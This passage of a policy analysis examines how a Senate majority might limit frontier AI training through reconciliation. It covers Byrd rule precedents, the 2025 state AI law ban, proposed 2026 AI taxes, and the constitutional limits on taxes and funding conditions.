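The first figure understates the loss because many people signed up and then didn't pay. The last figure comes from KFF's *Individual Market Enrollment Continues to Fall Through Mid-2026* (2026) and includes plans bought outside the act's marketplaces.

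*Obamacare Enrollment Falls by Nearly 3 Million in One Year* (Stonehill, 2026) reports that the Department of Health and Human Services attributed the drop to its crackdown on improper and fraudulent enrollments, while KFF's Cynthia Cox pointed to higher premiums. KFF's *How Has ACA Marketplace Enrollment Changed Across States in 2026?* offers some evidence for Cox's explanation. Enrollment fell in every state except New Mexico, the only state to fully replace the lost federal subsidies. One state can't settle the question, and the crackdown probably removed some enrollments too, but the loss of subsidies probably contributed substantially to the drop.

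KFF cites an estimate that the 2025 law and the loss of Democrats' subsidy increases will together leave 14 million more people uninsured by 2034. The marketplaces still cover far more than the roughly 11 million people they covered in early 2020, before those increases. The original subsidies have no expiry date, so ending them would take a new law.

### Why some parts survived

The Affordable Care Act's insurance rules had the best protection. Insurers must still accept every applicant and still can't charge sick people more. Democrats passed these rules with 60 Senate votes, and repealing them would normally take 60 too, because the Byrd rule restricts non-budgetary repeals as well as non-budgetary laws. Republicans have not held 60 Senate seats since the act passed. The tax credits of 2022 had no such protection, because 51 votes were enough to create or end them.

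A law is also harder to repeal once people benefit from it. By 2017 about 20 million people had coverage through the Affordable Care Act, and hospitals and state governments depended on the money it brought. Murkowski's state, Alaska, had expanded Medicaid in 2015. Republicans could easily promise repeal while President Obama was there to veto it, but they found it much harder to follow through when repeal would have taken coverage away from their own voters.

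Supporters of the Inflation Reduction Act hoped that factories would have the same effect, because most of the announced manufacturing investment was in districts that Republicans represented. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter in favor of keeping the energy credits, but nearly all of them then voted for the bill that cut the credits.

Their support did win some concessions. The House version would have given new wind and solar projects only 60 days to begin construction, but the final law gave them a year. It also spared batteries and geothermal power, which the House had wanted to cut off on the same schedule. Curry and Lee quote John Curtis, a Republican senator from Utah, who objected to the "inconsistency and unpredictability" that Congress imposes on businesses. Curtis wanted an orderly phase-out of the credits that took account of workers and lenders. Existing investments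 seem to have gained time for projects already in development, but little for later ones.

Investment also doesn't explain which incentives survived. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Congress's “One Big Beautiful Bill” Will Shrink Renewable Energy Investments* (2025) notes that nuclear and geothermal power kept many of their incentives, although wind, solar and electric vehicles had attracted far more money. Republicans had come to see those three as Democratic causes, while nuclear power had long had Republican support. The same party-line law had subsidized both groups, and the incentives for the less polarized technologies lasted better. This is some of the best evidence for keeping AI limits out of partisan politics, though cost mattered too, since ending the wind, solar and vehicle credits saved much more than ending the nuclear and geothermal ones would have.

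### Whether party-line laws are unstable

Curry and Lee use the Inflation Reduction Act and the 2025 law as a warning about governing without the minority party. They write that policies passed by expedited procedures can be unusually easy to reverse, citing 2016 research on repeals by the political scientists Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead. They add that at least half of the seven party-line victories they list since 2009 led to long repeal campaigns. They argue that the energy credits might have been different and better protected if Republicans had helped design them.

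The energy credits fit this argument well, but repeal campaigns often fail. No later Congress has repealed any of the seven laws outright. Democrats left most of the 2017 tax cuts alone when they controlled Congress and the White House in 2021 and 2022, and Republicans made many of them permanent in 2025. Congress loosened the Dodd–Frank Act's rules for smaller banks in 2018, with votes from both parties, but kept most of the law. The Inflation Reduction Act lost more than most of the seven, so it may be a poor guide to the others.

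Republicans also probably wouldn't have helped write a large climate law in 2022, so the realistic alternative to a fragile law was probably no law. A party that can act only once a decade may reasonably pass what it can and hope that part of it lasts.

Even when a law passed with support from both parties, a president can weaken its effect without asking Congress. The refrigerant cap of 2020 is still in force, but in May 2026 the EPA changed related rules, delaying standards by two to six years, according to Kolus and colleagues.

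### Factories and prohibitions

The Inflation Reduction Act could lose many of its credits and still have a lasting effect, because a battery plant it helped pay for that opened in 2024 doesn't disappear when Congress ends a tax credit in 2025. A prohibition, however, has effect only while it is in force. If Congress capped the size of AI training runs in 2029 and a later Congress lifted the cap in 2033, developers could begin larger runs the next day. They might catch up quickly, using chips and methods that had improved in the meantime.

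The four years would still have some value, since researchers could use them to make AI systems safer, and nobody could undo that work. But a cap meant to prevent a catastrophe has to last until the danger has passed, whereas a subsidy can do much of its good in a few years. Advocates of AI limits therefore have more reason than climate campaigners to worry about what the next government will do.

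Passing a cap with 60 Senate votes would help, because opponents would then need 60 votes to repeal it. But a president could still decline to enforce the cap, and it could end up like the duty to buy health insurance, which has carried no federal penalty since 2019.

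## What the Senate's budget rules have allowed and refused

A party without 60 senators would have to put its limits on AI in a reconciliation bill, where the Byrd rule excludes provisions whose budgetary effect is "merely incidental". The statute doesn't define that phrase, so the best guide is the parliamentarian's advice in earlier cases.

That record is patchy. Only 10 of the 127 objections and waiver motions the Senate dealt with under the Byrd rule up to November 2016 concerned the "merely incidental" test, according to a count in *Top budget expert makes case for minimum wage in reconciliation*, from the free-market think tank R Street. Most of the parliamentarian's advice goes to Senate staff by email. The Senate Budget Committee published a large collection of it in 2022, and *The Senate's Shadow Doctrine* (Gould, 2024) uses that collection and interviews with Senate staff to work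 out the principles behind the advice.

### Why a large budget effect did not save the minimum wage

In early 2021 Democrats tried to include a $15 federal minimum wage in their pandemic relief bill. They had a serious argument that it belonged there, because higher wages raise tax revenue and reduce the number of workers who qualify for federal benefits. Gould cites estimates that the increase would raise payroll and income tax revenue by about $40 billion a year and cut benefit spending by $31 billion a year. CBO instead expected it to add $54 billion to deficits over ten years. The Byrd rule doesn't require savings, so either estimate would have counted as a budgetary effect.

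Elizabeth MacDonough, the parliamentarian, advised in February 2021 that the wage increase broke the rule. Weil says her reason was that the increase's main purpose was to change labor policy, but Gould reports that her advice included no explanation.

Senate staff suggested two reasons to Gould. The first is that the budget effects were mostly indirect. Apart from the pay of a few federal employees and higher prices for some things the government buys, they depended on how employers and workers responded. Almost any important law affects the budget in this way, so giving such effects full weight would open reconciliation to nearly everything. The second reason is that the wage increase was an order to private employers, and most of its effects would have been in the private sector.

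A cap on AI training runs would have both problems. It would be an order to private companies, and it would affect the budget only indirectly, for example by changing how much tax those companies paid.

Gould thinks precedent would probably have allowed an indirect version of the wage increase. The government would have taxed employers who paid less than a set wage and given the money to their workers. This would have had almost the same effect as a higher minimum wage, but Democrats never seriously tried it. Gould suspects they didn't want to be seen raising taxes.

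### When the money was large and direct

The size of a budget effect is a poor guide to whether a provision survives:

| Provision | Estimated budget effect | Parliamentarian's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal the duties to buy and offer health insurance (2015) | Saves about $147 billion over ten years | Refused |
| Keep those duties but cut the penalties to zero (2015) | Saves about $130 billion over ten years | Allowed |
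| Let churches and charities take part in political campaigns (2017) | Costs $2.1 billion over five years | Refused |
| $15 minimum wage (2021) | Costs $54 billion over ten years | Refused |
| Legal status for about 8 million immigrants (2021) | Costs $140 billion | Refused |

The immigration proposal failed even though it would have affected the budget directly. People who gained legal status would have qualified for federal benefits, which would have increased government spending. MacDonough still called the proposal a "tremendous and enduring policy change that dwarfs its budgetary impact". Legal status would also have let people work in almost any job, sponsor relatives and live without fear of deportation, and none of those changes would have appeared in a budget estimate.

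MacDonough's second argument was that if 51 senators could grant legal status through reconciliation, 51 senators could later use it to take legal status away from any immigrant. Gould calls this principle symmetry, meaning that a majority can use reconciliation to undo anything that can be done through it. If Congress limited AI through reconciliation, a later majority could repeal the limit the same way.

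Gould doubts that $140 billion can be "merely incidental" to anything in the ordinary meaning of the words. The parliamentarian has to weigh dollars against changes in people's lives with no common unit for comparing them, so drafters often can't predict the ruling.

The rulings on drug prices in 2022 were easier to explain. The Inflation Reduction Act limits what Medicare patients pay for insulin to $35 a month, and Democrats wanted the same limit for private insurance. MacDonough advised that the private limit broke the rule, but Democrats left it in the bill and made Republicans object to it on the Senate floor. Fifty-seven senators, including seven Republicans, voted to waive the rule, three fewer than needed, so the private limit was removed. As with the penalties for raising drug prices, the difference was probably that federal money pays for drugs in Medicare but not in private insurance.

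### Adjusting a program and abolishing it

The two health insurance rulings in the table came less than a month apart. The Congressional Research Service's *The Senate’s Byrd Rule* (2025) reprints the parliamentarian's reasons. The parliamentarian considered repealing the duty to buy insurance a "massive, national policy change", but said lawmakers could use reconciliation to "adjust the levers on the budgetary aspects of broad policy structures", which included setting the penalty for not having it to zero.

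Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, objected that this was like having speed limits without fines. He warned that a majority could use the same method to remove the penalties for breaking an environmental law while leaving the law on the books. Even an AI law that passed with 60 votes could lose its fines this way, though the parliamentarian might not allow it if the fines brought in too little money to have much effect on the budget.

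The same distinction decided a fight over the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2025. Republicans first tried to cut the limit on the bureau's funding to zero, and MacDonough advised against it. They then proposed lowering the limit from 12% to 6.5% of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses, and this became law. Zero was acceptable for a penalty but not for an agency's budget, probably because an agency can't operate without money.

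MacDonough advised against dozens of provisions in that year's bill, according to Bloomberg Law's *GOP's 'Big' Bill Gets Smaller as Senate Parliamentarian Rules* (2025). Many were regulatory, including one that would have repealed emissions standards for cars. Another would have let the president reorganize or abolish federal agencies without Congress's approval, The Hill reported. Government Executive's *Most fed-targeting provisions in Senate reconciliation bill don't pass Byrd muster* (2025) describes similar rulings on federal workers' unions, retirement benefits and job protections. One proposal would have charged new federal employees more for their pensions unless they gave up their civil service protections. It failed even though it would have raised money and left workers a choice, so putting a price on a policy doesn't guarantee that it will pass the parliamentarian's review.

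A budget bill could change few fees or fines for frontier AI, because Congress hasn't created a federal licence or safety duty for AI developers.

### Narrow targets and committee boundaries

A provision can also fail because it affects too few organizations. In 2017 Republicans tried to cut off federal money to Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions and other reproductive health care. Their bill didn't name the organization, but CBO found that no other met its criteria. The parliamentarian advised that singling out one organization mattered more than the small change in spending. The parliamentarian's office used similar reasoning against provisions that would have affected one pipeline, three airlines or three states recovering from disasters. A Senate staffer told Gould that provisions aimed at three or fewer organizations never survive.

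Gould predicted that drafters would get around this by including a few extra organizations, and in 2025 they did. The 2017 criteria covered only providers that received more than $350 million a year from Medicaid. The 2025 version lowered the threshold to $800,000, which also affected at least two other providers. It became law as a one-year ban. Only a few companies train frontier AI models, so a provision aimed at them would need a similarly broad definition.

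Committee jurisdiction could also be a problem. In May 2026 MacDonough advised against the security money for President Trump's White House ballroom. According to *Golden Ballroom Slush Fund Violates Byrd Rule, According to Senate Parliamentarian*, from Senator Merkley's office, such a large project would involve agencies that the Judiciary Committee, which submitted the provision, doesn't oversee. AI policy also falls under many committees, including Commerce, Armed Services and Energy.

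The parliamentarian's office tends to reject provisions on some subjects regardless of how much money is involved. Gould found no case in which the office had accepted a contested change to criminal law, and one staffer thought it also disliked provisions that override state law.

### Conditions on federal money

Congress has much more freedom to attach conditions to money it spends. The Inflation Reduction Act gave energy projects larger tax credits if they paid the wages the Labor Department considers standard in the area. Republicans challenged this as "merely incidental", but MacDonough allowed it. Gould thinks this was right, because Congress can have several goals for its spending and the parliamentarian has no good way to decide which is the real one. R Street's *Limits of Budget Reconciliation Under the Byrd Rule’s “Merely Incidental” Test* likewise concludes that a regulatory requirement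 attached as a spending condition "will usually survive".

A spending provision can still violate the Byrd Rule if it undermines an ordinary law. Some of the border security money in the 2026 immigration enforcement bill would have paid for screening children who arrived without their parents. *Senate Parliamentarian Advises Byrd Rule Violations*, a Senate Budget Committee summary published by Democrats, reports that this funding violated the rule because it weakened the protections that an older human trafficking law gives these children.

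### The ban on state AI laws

The closest precedent for putting AI policy into a budget bill is Republicans' 2025 attempt to stop states from regulating AI. The House version of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act would have barred states and local governments from enforcing "any law or regulation" on AI for ten years, with an exception for criminal law. The same section would also have given the Commerce Department $500 million to update its computer systems, partly with AI. The House passed the bill 215 to 214 in May, CIO Dive reported.

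Weil argued that month that the ban clearly broke the Byrd rule. State AI laws might change what federal agencies pay for AI products, but any effect on the budget would be remote. The ban could therefore stay only if it was a necessary condition of the $500 million, and Weil thought that claim "strains credulity", since the Commerce Department can buy new software whether or not California regulates chatbots. Weil added that the minimum wage and immigration proposals would have affected the federal budget far more directly than the ban, and both had failed.

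Weil saw three ways for Republicans to keep the ban in the bill. They could hope that no senator objected, pressure or replace the parliamentarian, or have the presiding officer ignore the advice. Weil thought an objection was likely because Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had already attacked the ban.

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, found a fourth way by rewriting the ban as a condition on federal money. States that kept enforcing their AI laws would lose money from a $42.45 billion program that extends broadband to places without it. The bill would add $500 million to that program. On June 21, Democrats announced that MacDonough had accepted the new version. Inside Global Tech called the decision a surprise and attributed it to the ban's link to federal spending.

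But Democrats and outside observers worried that the wording put the whole $42 billion at risk, and MacDonough reopened the review. On June 27 she advised that the provision could stay only if its conditions applied to the new $500 million, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause*.

Neither decision came with a published explanation. The two sums may have been treated differently because the bill itself provided the $500 million, so the condition was part of the terms for spending it. Congress had appropriated the rest in 2021 through the ordinary process, and a condition on that money would have changed the terms of an existing law.

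The June 27 advice left the ban with very little force. If the government had divided the money equally among the 50 states, each would have risked losing

$500 million ÷ 50 = $10 million,

compared with about $850 million if the condition had covered the original program. California or New York could easily have given up $10 million to keep its AI laws. In 2022, by contrast, drug companies had far too much Medicare revenue at stake to refuse to negotiate prices.

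### How the ban lost 99 to 1

The ban still needed a majority. If every Democrat voted to remove it, only four Republicans had to join them. According to Axios, some Republican senators thought their own states had good AI laws, and some didn't want to put popular broadband grants at risk. Inside Privacy lists the ban's opponents as 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, state legislators from all 50 states and members of both parties in Congress.

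Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, was worried about the provision's effect on state laws that protect children online and consumers' privacy. She and Cruz agreed on a version that would last five years and exempt some of those laws, but she then abandoned the deal and proposed removing the whole provision, with support from the Democrat Maria Cantwell. Early on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, cast the only vote to keep it.

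The margin overstates how much senators disliked the ban. Cruz already knew the ban would lose and suggested accepting Blackburn's amendment without a recorded vote. Blackburn insisted on one, and even Cruz voted to remove the ban. A vote a few days earlier would probably have been much closer.

The ruling is somewhat encouraging for supporters of AI limits because it shows that AI policy can enter a reconciliation bill as a condition on new money. By Gould's principle of symmetry, the parliamentarian should be as willing to let Congress reward states for regulating AI as for not regulating it. But Cruz was trying to prevent regulation, so the case is a precedent only for the method of attaching conditions to new money. The 99 votes also aren't evidence that a majority supports federal limits, since they came from senators who wanted more regulation, others who wanted to protect their states'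 powers, and others who had given up on the ban.

Republicans have since tried the same method for voting rules. In June 2026 Senator Lindsey Graham of South Carolina offered the SAVE America Act, which would tighten those rules, as an amendment to the immigration enforcement bill. MacDonough had advised that the amendment broke the Byrd rule, and the motion to waive the rule failed 48 to 50, without even a simple majority, according to the Senate Periodical Press Gallery (2026). The next month House Republicans turned the act's requirements into conditions on federal grants, as Democracy Docket's *House Republicans relaunch SAVE America Act push in new reconciliation package* describes.

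### How firm the rules are

When the parliamentarian advises against a provision, majorities usually rewrite it, as Cruz did, or drop it. The most direct of their stronger options is to replace the parliamentarian. Roll Call attributes much of the turnover since the 1980s to personal working relationships, but in 2001 Trent Lott, then the Republican majority leader, dismissed Robert Dove after Dove gave advice that made it harder to pass tax cuts through reconciliation. Senate Republicans have so far resisted President Trump's demands to dismiss MacDonough, including one in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Republicans brush off Trump demand to oust nonpartisan Senate rulekeeper* (2026).

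The majority could also have the presiding officer reject the parliamentarian's advice. Some House Democrats wanted Vice President Harris to do this for a minimum wage increase in 2021, but the White House declined. Overruling the parliamentarian would not have changed the outcome, since only 42 senators voted to waive the rule for the increase.

Republicans bypassed the parliamentarian twice in 2025. In one case, they wanted to make most of the 2017 tax cuts permanent, but the Byrd rule bars a bill from adding to deficits after the years it covers. Congress usually measures a bill's cost against a baseline, a budget forecast based on existing law. The cuts were about to expire under that law, so extending them would be very expensive. Republicans instead used a baseline in which the cuts continued, so extending them appeared to cost nothing. CBO estimated that the Senate bill would add about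 $3.3 trillion to deficits over ten years by the usual method and reduce them by about $0.5 trillion by the Republican one.

Republicans avoided asking MacDonough to rule on the baseline. They argued that the choice belonged to Graham, the Budget Committee chair, and the Senate backed them 53 to 47. Their argument had some basis, because the presiding officer relies on the chair for estimates of a bill's budgetary effects, as the Congressional Research Service notes. But accepting it let the majority choose the numbers used to judge its own bill.

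The other case was outside reconciliation. In May 2025 Republicans used the Congressional Review Act, which lets a simple majority cancel recent federal regulations, against waivers that allowed California to set stricter vehicle emissions standards than the federal government. One waiver covered California's plan to end sales of new gasoline-only cars by 2035. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had concluded that the act didn't apply to the waivers, and MacDonough agreed. Republicans had the Senate decide the question by majority vote, and the Senate then voted 51 to 44 to cancel the 2035 waiver. John Thune, the majority leader, called it a narrow dispute about the accountability office's role, while Democrats called it an attack on the filibuster.

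These cases suggest that a majority can bend the rules when its members agree on the goal and have a plausible legal argument. Such an argument would be harder to find for a cap on AI training, which is plainly regulation. A majority could still have the presiding officer declare the cap budgetary, but nearly all its members would have to support breaking the rules so openly. With that much support, the majority could probably abolish the filibuster for ordinary bills and pass the cap without claiming it was budgetary.

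## Whether a tax or a funding condition could limit frontier AI

A party with 51 Senate votes that won't break the chamber's rules can still try to limit AI by taxing it or by attaching conditions to federal money. Members of Congress proposed several AI taxes in the summer of 2026, but most sponsors cared more about raising revenue than slowing AI, and none proposed a tax on training runs themselves.

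### The taxes proposed in 2026

| Sponsor | What the proposal taxes | Rate | Main stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders (S. 4825) | Ownership of companies with over $200 million a year in AI revenue | 50%, paid in new shares | Public control of AI, including the ability to slow it, and payments to the public |
| Greg Casar (H.R. 10044) | Sales of AI services | 2% of the value of tokens or 3% of revenue, whichever is more, rising with unemployment | Paying for jobs and slowing job losses |
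| Ron Wyden (staff paper) | Revenue of data center operators | Low single digits | Money for affected workers and communities |
| Mark Warner (S. 5054) | No new tax, but AI data centers lose a tax break unless they have a green-building certificate | None | Greener data centers and more disclosure |
| Andrea Salinas (H.R. 10102) | Electricity that data centers use | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Money for housing, public lands and infrastructure |

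Sanders is an independent who sits with the Democrats, and the other four are Democrats. The Sanders bill would do the most to control AI. A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million to the Treasury, plus one more for every share it issued later. Osmonbekov's article for Fortune, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026), names OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as the companies that would pay. But the bill's text, the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, covers any company that develops or sells a model trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, as well as chipmakers, data center owners and makers of advanced robots.

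Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill for an AI sovereign wealth fund would have a seven-member commission vote the government's shares. In his office's announcement, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sanders says of AI that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down." An annual payout of 5% of $7 trillion would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass under Republican control.

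Casar's bill taxes tokens, the small units of data in which developers measure and sell the use of their models. Because a company could reduce this tax by redefining tokens, the bill also includes a tax on revenue, and the company pays whichever is higher, as Casar explained in an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*. The starting rates apply while unemployment is at or below 5%. In The American Prospect's *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026), Casar had wanted the tax to also count the computing power used to train models, but the bill relies on tokens and revenue. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of models, a sign that a tax of this size would not stop Anthropic from training them.

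Wyden's paper, the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*, is the most explicit that its purpose is revenue. Wyden is the senior Democrat on the committee, which writes the Senate's tax bills. The paper says the changes "will not end data center development". It would also end several tax breaks for new data centers. Some companies run data centers only for their own AI services, so they have no separate data center revenue to tax. For the largest of these companies, the staff would estimate a minimum revenue from their costs plus a profit margin.

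The Salinas tax would hardly affect a training run. A hypothetical run that draws 100 megawatts for 100 days would use 240 million kilowatt-hours, and its developer would owe $2.4 million in tax, while the computing power alone might cost hundreds of millions.

### Why a tax that stops training raises no money

Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, written for the Tax Policy Center, point out that an AI tax both slows the use of AI and raises revenue, but "these two objectives pull in opposite directions". If the tax sharply reduces AI use, there is little left to tax, and if it raises a lot of money, it probably isn't slowing AI much.

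Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers plan ten training runs in a year, each needing $1 billion of computing power. They expect the least promising run to be worth $1.25 billion to them, the next $1.5 billion, and so on in equal steps up to $3.5 billion. Congress then taxes the computing power. A developer goes ahead with a run only if it is worth at least its cost plus the tax.

| Tax rate | Tax on each run | Runs that go ahead | Revenue |
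|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $0.25 billion | 10 | $2.5 billion |
| 50% | $0.5 billion | 9 | $4.5 billion |
| 100% | $1 billion | 7 | $7 billion |
| 150% | $1.5 billion | 5 | $7.5 billion |
| 200% | $2 billion | 3 | $6 billion |
| 250% | $2.5 billion | 1 | $2.5 billion |
| 300% | $3 billion | 0 | $0 |

If *r* is the rate written as a decimal, the number of runs in the table is 11 − 4*r* up to a rate of 250%, so revenue in billions of dollars is

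R = r × (11 − 4r).

This formula peaks at a rate of about 138%, where roughly half the runs still go ahead.

The 25% and 250% taxes both raise $2.5 billion, but the 25% tax stops no runs and the 250% tax stops nine. The 250% tax would therefore be much harder to defend under the Byrd rule's "merely incidental" test. At 300% the tax raises nothing, so it might not count as a change in revenue.

In a footnote, Gould considers a tax so high that almost nobody pays it. The parliamentarian might find its revenue merely incidental to the change in behavior, though Gould found no real example. The parliamentarian's office hasn't tried to separate taxes that raise money from taxes that change behavior. Gould thinks this is sensible, because taxes on gasoline and tobacco do both.

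The test officially concerns effects, but several Senate staff members told Gould that a sponsor's intent counts in practice. Another thought it counted for little because nearly every provision has some policy motive. A sponsor who promotes a tax as a way to slow AI could give opponents an argument to use before the parliamentarian.

Uncertainty about revenue might help a large tax on training. Nobody knows how developers would respond to it, so CBO might decline to give a figure. According to the Congressional Research Service, under a 1993 precedent a provision can still count as budgetary if CBO confirms that it would change revenue but can't say by how much. The tax would then meet the requirement for some budgetary change, but the parliamentarian would still have to weigh an unknown amount against a large change in policy.

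A 2025 ruling shows that calling something a tax isn't enough to satisfy the Senate's Byrd Rule. Republicans wanted to tax investors who pay for other people's lawsuits in return for a share of the winnings. According to the Senate Budget Committee Democrats' *More Provisions Violate Byrd Rule in Republicans' “One Big, Beautiful Bill”* (2025), the tax would have applied to gross proceeds, with no allowance for losses. Robertson (2025), in *Inventors relieved as US litigation finance tax hits Senate parliamentarian snag*, puts the rate at 32% and reports critics' warnings that it could have effectively ended this kind of funding in patent cases. MacDonough, the parliamentarian, advised that the tax broke the rule. This is the closest known case to a tax that threatens to end the activity it falls on, though one ruling on an unusual tax can't settle whether a tax on AI would pass the same test.

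### Five designs under the Byrd rule

MacDonough has not publicly ruled on any of the designs below. The verdicts are inferences from the text of the rule and from her office's advice on other bills.

| Design | Does it change spending or revenue? | Is it within a tax or spending committee's jurisdiction? | Is the money "merely incidental"? | Likely verdict (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause on training above a compute threshold | Only indirectly | Probably not | Yes | Almost certainly fails |
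| Licence requirement | Through fees and fines | Probably not | Yes, because the money comes from the duty | Very probably fails |
| Excise tax on training compute | Yes, unless it stops all training | Yes | Depends on the rate | Probably passes at a moderate rate, doubtful at a prohibitive one |
| Tax waived for developers who pass safety tests | Yes, if some developers are likely to pay | Yes for the tax, unclear for the tests | Depends on the revenue and on how detailed the tests are | Uncertain |
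| Safety conditions on federal contracts or grants | Yes, if the bill provides the money | Yes, for the committee that provides it | Usually not, for new money | Probably passes for new money, probably fails for existing contracts |

The rule's other three tests are less important here. A tax normally reduces the deficit, a grant program can have an end date, and none of these designs changes Social Security.

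The pause has no real budgetary purpose. A threshold makes it more precise but doesn't turn it into a tax. A licence requirement could bring in fees, which Congress could set high, but its main effect would still be to stop anyone from training a large model without permission. Gould also finds that the parliamentarian's office is friendlier to provisions that work through existing programs, and a licensing agency for AI would be new.

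The waived tax is the most interesting design because it could make safety testing the cheaper choice. The Congressional Research Service describes a useful check for whether a requirement is a genuine term of a tax, which is whether the revenue estimate would change if the Senate removed the requirement. Removing the testing requirement would change the estimate, because developers who expected to pass the tests would then have to pay the tax. The Inflation Reduction Act's larger tax credits for energy projects that paid standard wages are also a favorable precedent.

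But in 2025 MacDonough advised against a proposal to require parents to get a certificate of their child's eligibility before claiming the earned income tax credit, which supports low-paid workers. So a certificate requirement can draw her objection even when it decides who gets a tax benefit. She also advised against the same bill's exemption of a few religious colleges from a tax on college endowments, which suggests that a waiver only two or three AI developers could use would also be at risk.

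Warner's bill offers a model for such a waiver. As King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains, companies can normally deduct the full cost of certain equipment in the year they start using it. The bill would deny this deduction to AI data centers without a Gold or Platinum certificate from LEED, a private rating system for green buildings, or an approved equivalent. Congress wouldn't have to create a regulator because the certificate already exists. Frontier AI has no comparably settled safety certificate. If a bill required the Commerce Department to write the tests for one, opponents could object that this was regulation and belonged to a different committee.

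The design also has a problem under the Byrd rule, because the tax would raise nothing if every developer passed the tests, and its revenue would then look incidental. The budgetary case would be strongest if many developers were likely to fail or refuse the tests and pay the tax.

### Looking for an equivalent of Medicare

Drug price negotiation probably survived the Byrd rule because lower prices save Medicare money. A cap on AI training wouldn't directly save the government money. It could even reduce tax revenue by slowing the AI industry and investment in it.

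In 2025 the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. These contracts are useful business, but they are small next to the roughly $700 billion that the Finance Committee staff expect the largest data center companies to spend on data centers in 2026. A developer that disliked the government's safety conditions could give up such a contract far more easily than a drug company could give up Medicare. Most contract money also comes from annual spending bills, which need 60 votes in the Senate, so a reconciliation bill would probably have to provide new money to attach its conditions to.

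Tax breaks might offer more leverage, since developers and their suppliers buy so much equipment. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on servers and pays the 21% corporate tax. Deducting the whole cost at once saves it $2.1 billion in tax this year. If it lost the break and had to deduct the cost in, say, five equal yearly parts, it would still save $2.1 billion in total, but later. With interest at 8%, the delay would cost it about $290 million, or 3% of the servers' price. A safety condition on the tax break would therefore put about as much pressure on the company as a 3% tax on the servers, and it would have little effect on a developer with no profits to deduct the cost from.

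The delay also creates a Byrd rule problem. *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, by Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson, estimates that Warner's change would raise $29.9 billion from 2027 to 2036. By their figures, it would raise money through 2033 but lose a little in each of the last three years, because companies would still be claiming deductions they would otherwise have taken earlier. If those losses continued past the period the bill covers, drafters would have to offset them with other savings in the same part of the bill.

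Congress could also create a stronger link by attaching safety conditions to new benefits for developers, such as cheap loans, federal land or insurance against very large lawsuits. Each of these would cost or risk federal money. A rich developer would accept strict limits only if the offer were generous, and advocates of AI limits may not want to subsidize the companies they are trying to slow down.

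Unemployment is another possible link. If AI puts people out of work, the government pays more in benefits and collects less in wage taxes, and Casar's tax rates would rise as this happened. That is a good reason to tax AI, but it doesn't make a cap on training a necessary term of the tax. The budget savings from avoiding a catastrophe would be even harder to use, since CBO has no good way to estimate them.

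### What the Constitution allows

Courts rarely strike down a federal tax because it discourages the activity it taxes. In *Sonzinsky v. United States* (1937), the Supreme Court upheld a $200 annual tax on firearms dealers and declined to look into Congress's motives. In *United States v. Sanchez* (1950), it upheld a $100-an-ounce tax on some transfers of marijuana and said a tax can be valid even if it "definitely deters the activities taxed".

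The main case on the other side is *Bailey v. Drexel Furniture* (1922). Congress had imposed a tax of 10% of a year's profits on companies that knowingly employed children. The Court called this a penalty, partly because a company owed the full amount whether it employed one child for a day or hundreds all year, and partly because the tax applied only to knowing violations. A tax that rises steadily with the computing power a developer uses would look much less like a penalty than a large flat charge for crossing a threshold.

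The Court used similar reasoning in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the first major challenge to the Affordable Care Act. Five justices accepted the payment for going without health insurance as a tax because it usually cost less than insurance, the IRS collected it, and people who paid it had broken no other law. The other four thought it was a penalty. Gould expects senators could have the same argument over a Byrd rule challenge, and sees no clear way for the parliamentarian to settle it.

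Congress may not need its taxing power to limit AI, however. In 1922 the Court thought Congress had no power to ban child labor, so it struck down the charge on child labor once it found that the charge was a penalty. The modern Court reads Congress's power over interstate commerce much more broadly. Frontier developers sell their models nationwide, and training one is clearly an economic activity, unlike the failure to buy insurance that divided the justices in 2012. Congress could probably ban large training runs outright, and therefore penalize them too.

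The tax's defenders could safely argue in court that the charge is a regulation of commerce, but making that argument in the Senate would help opponents who wanted to remove it under the Byrd rule. For a tax on training, the Senate's rules are probably a larger obstacle than a court challenge.

The Sanders bill raises a different problem because it would take a share of companies' ownership. Its drafters call this an excise tax on AI activity. Opponents could call it a taking of property without compensation, or a direct tax, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court upheld a tax on some foreign profits but left open whether Congress may tax holdings or wealth.

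The Constitution also limits funding conditions. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to withhold 5% of federal highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. The Court said such conditions must be clear, serve the general welfare, relate to the purpose of the money and not require anything unconstitutional, and it warned that too much financial pressure could become compulsion. In *NFIB*, seven justices found that Congress had applied too much pressure by threatening states with the loss of all their Medicaid money, which could be over 10% of a state's budget, unless they expanded the program. A condition that pushed states to regulate AI would be legally safer if it put a modest amount of related money at stake.

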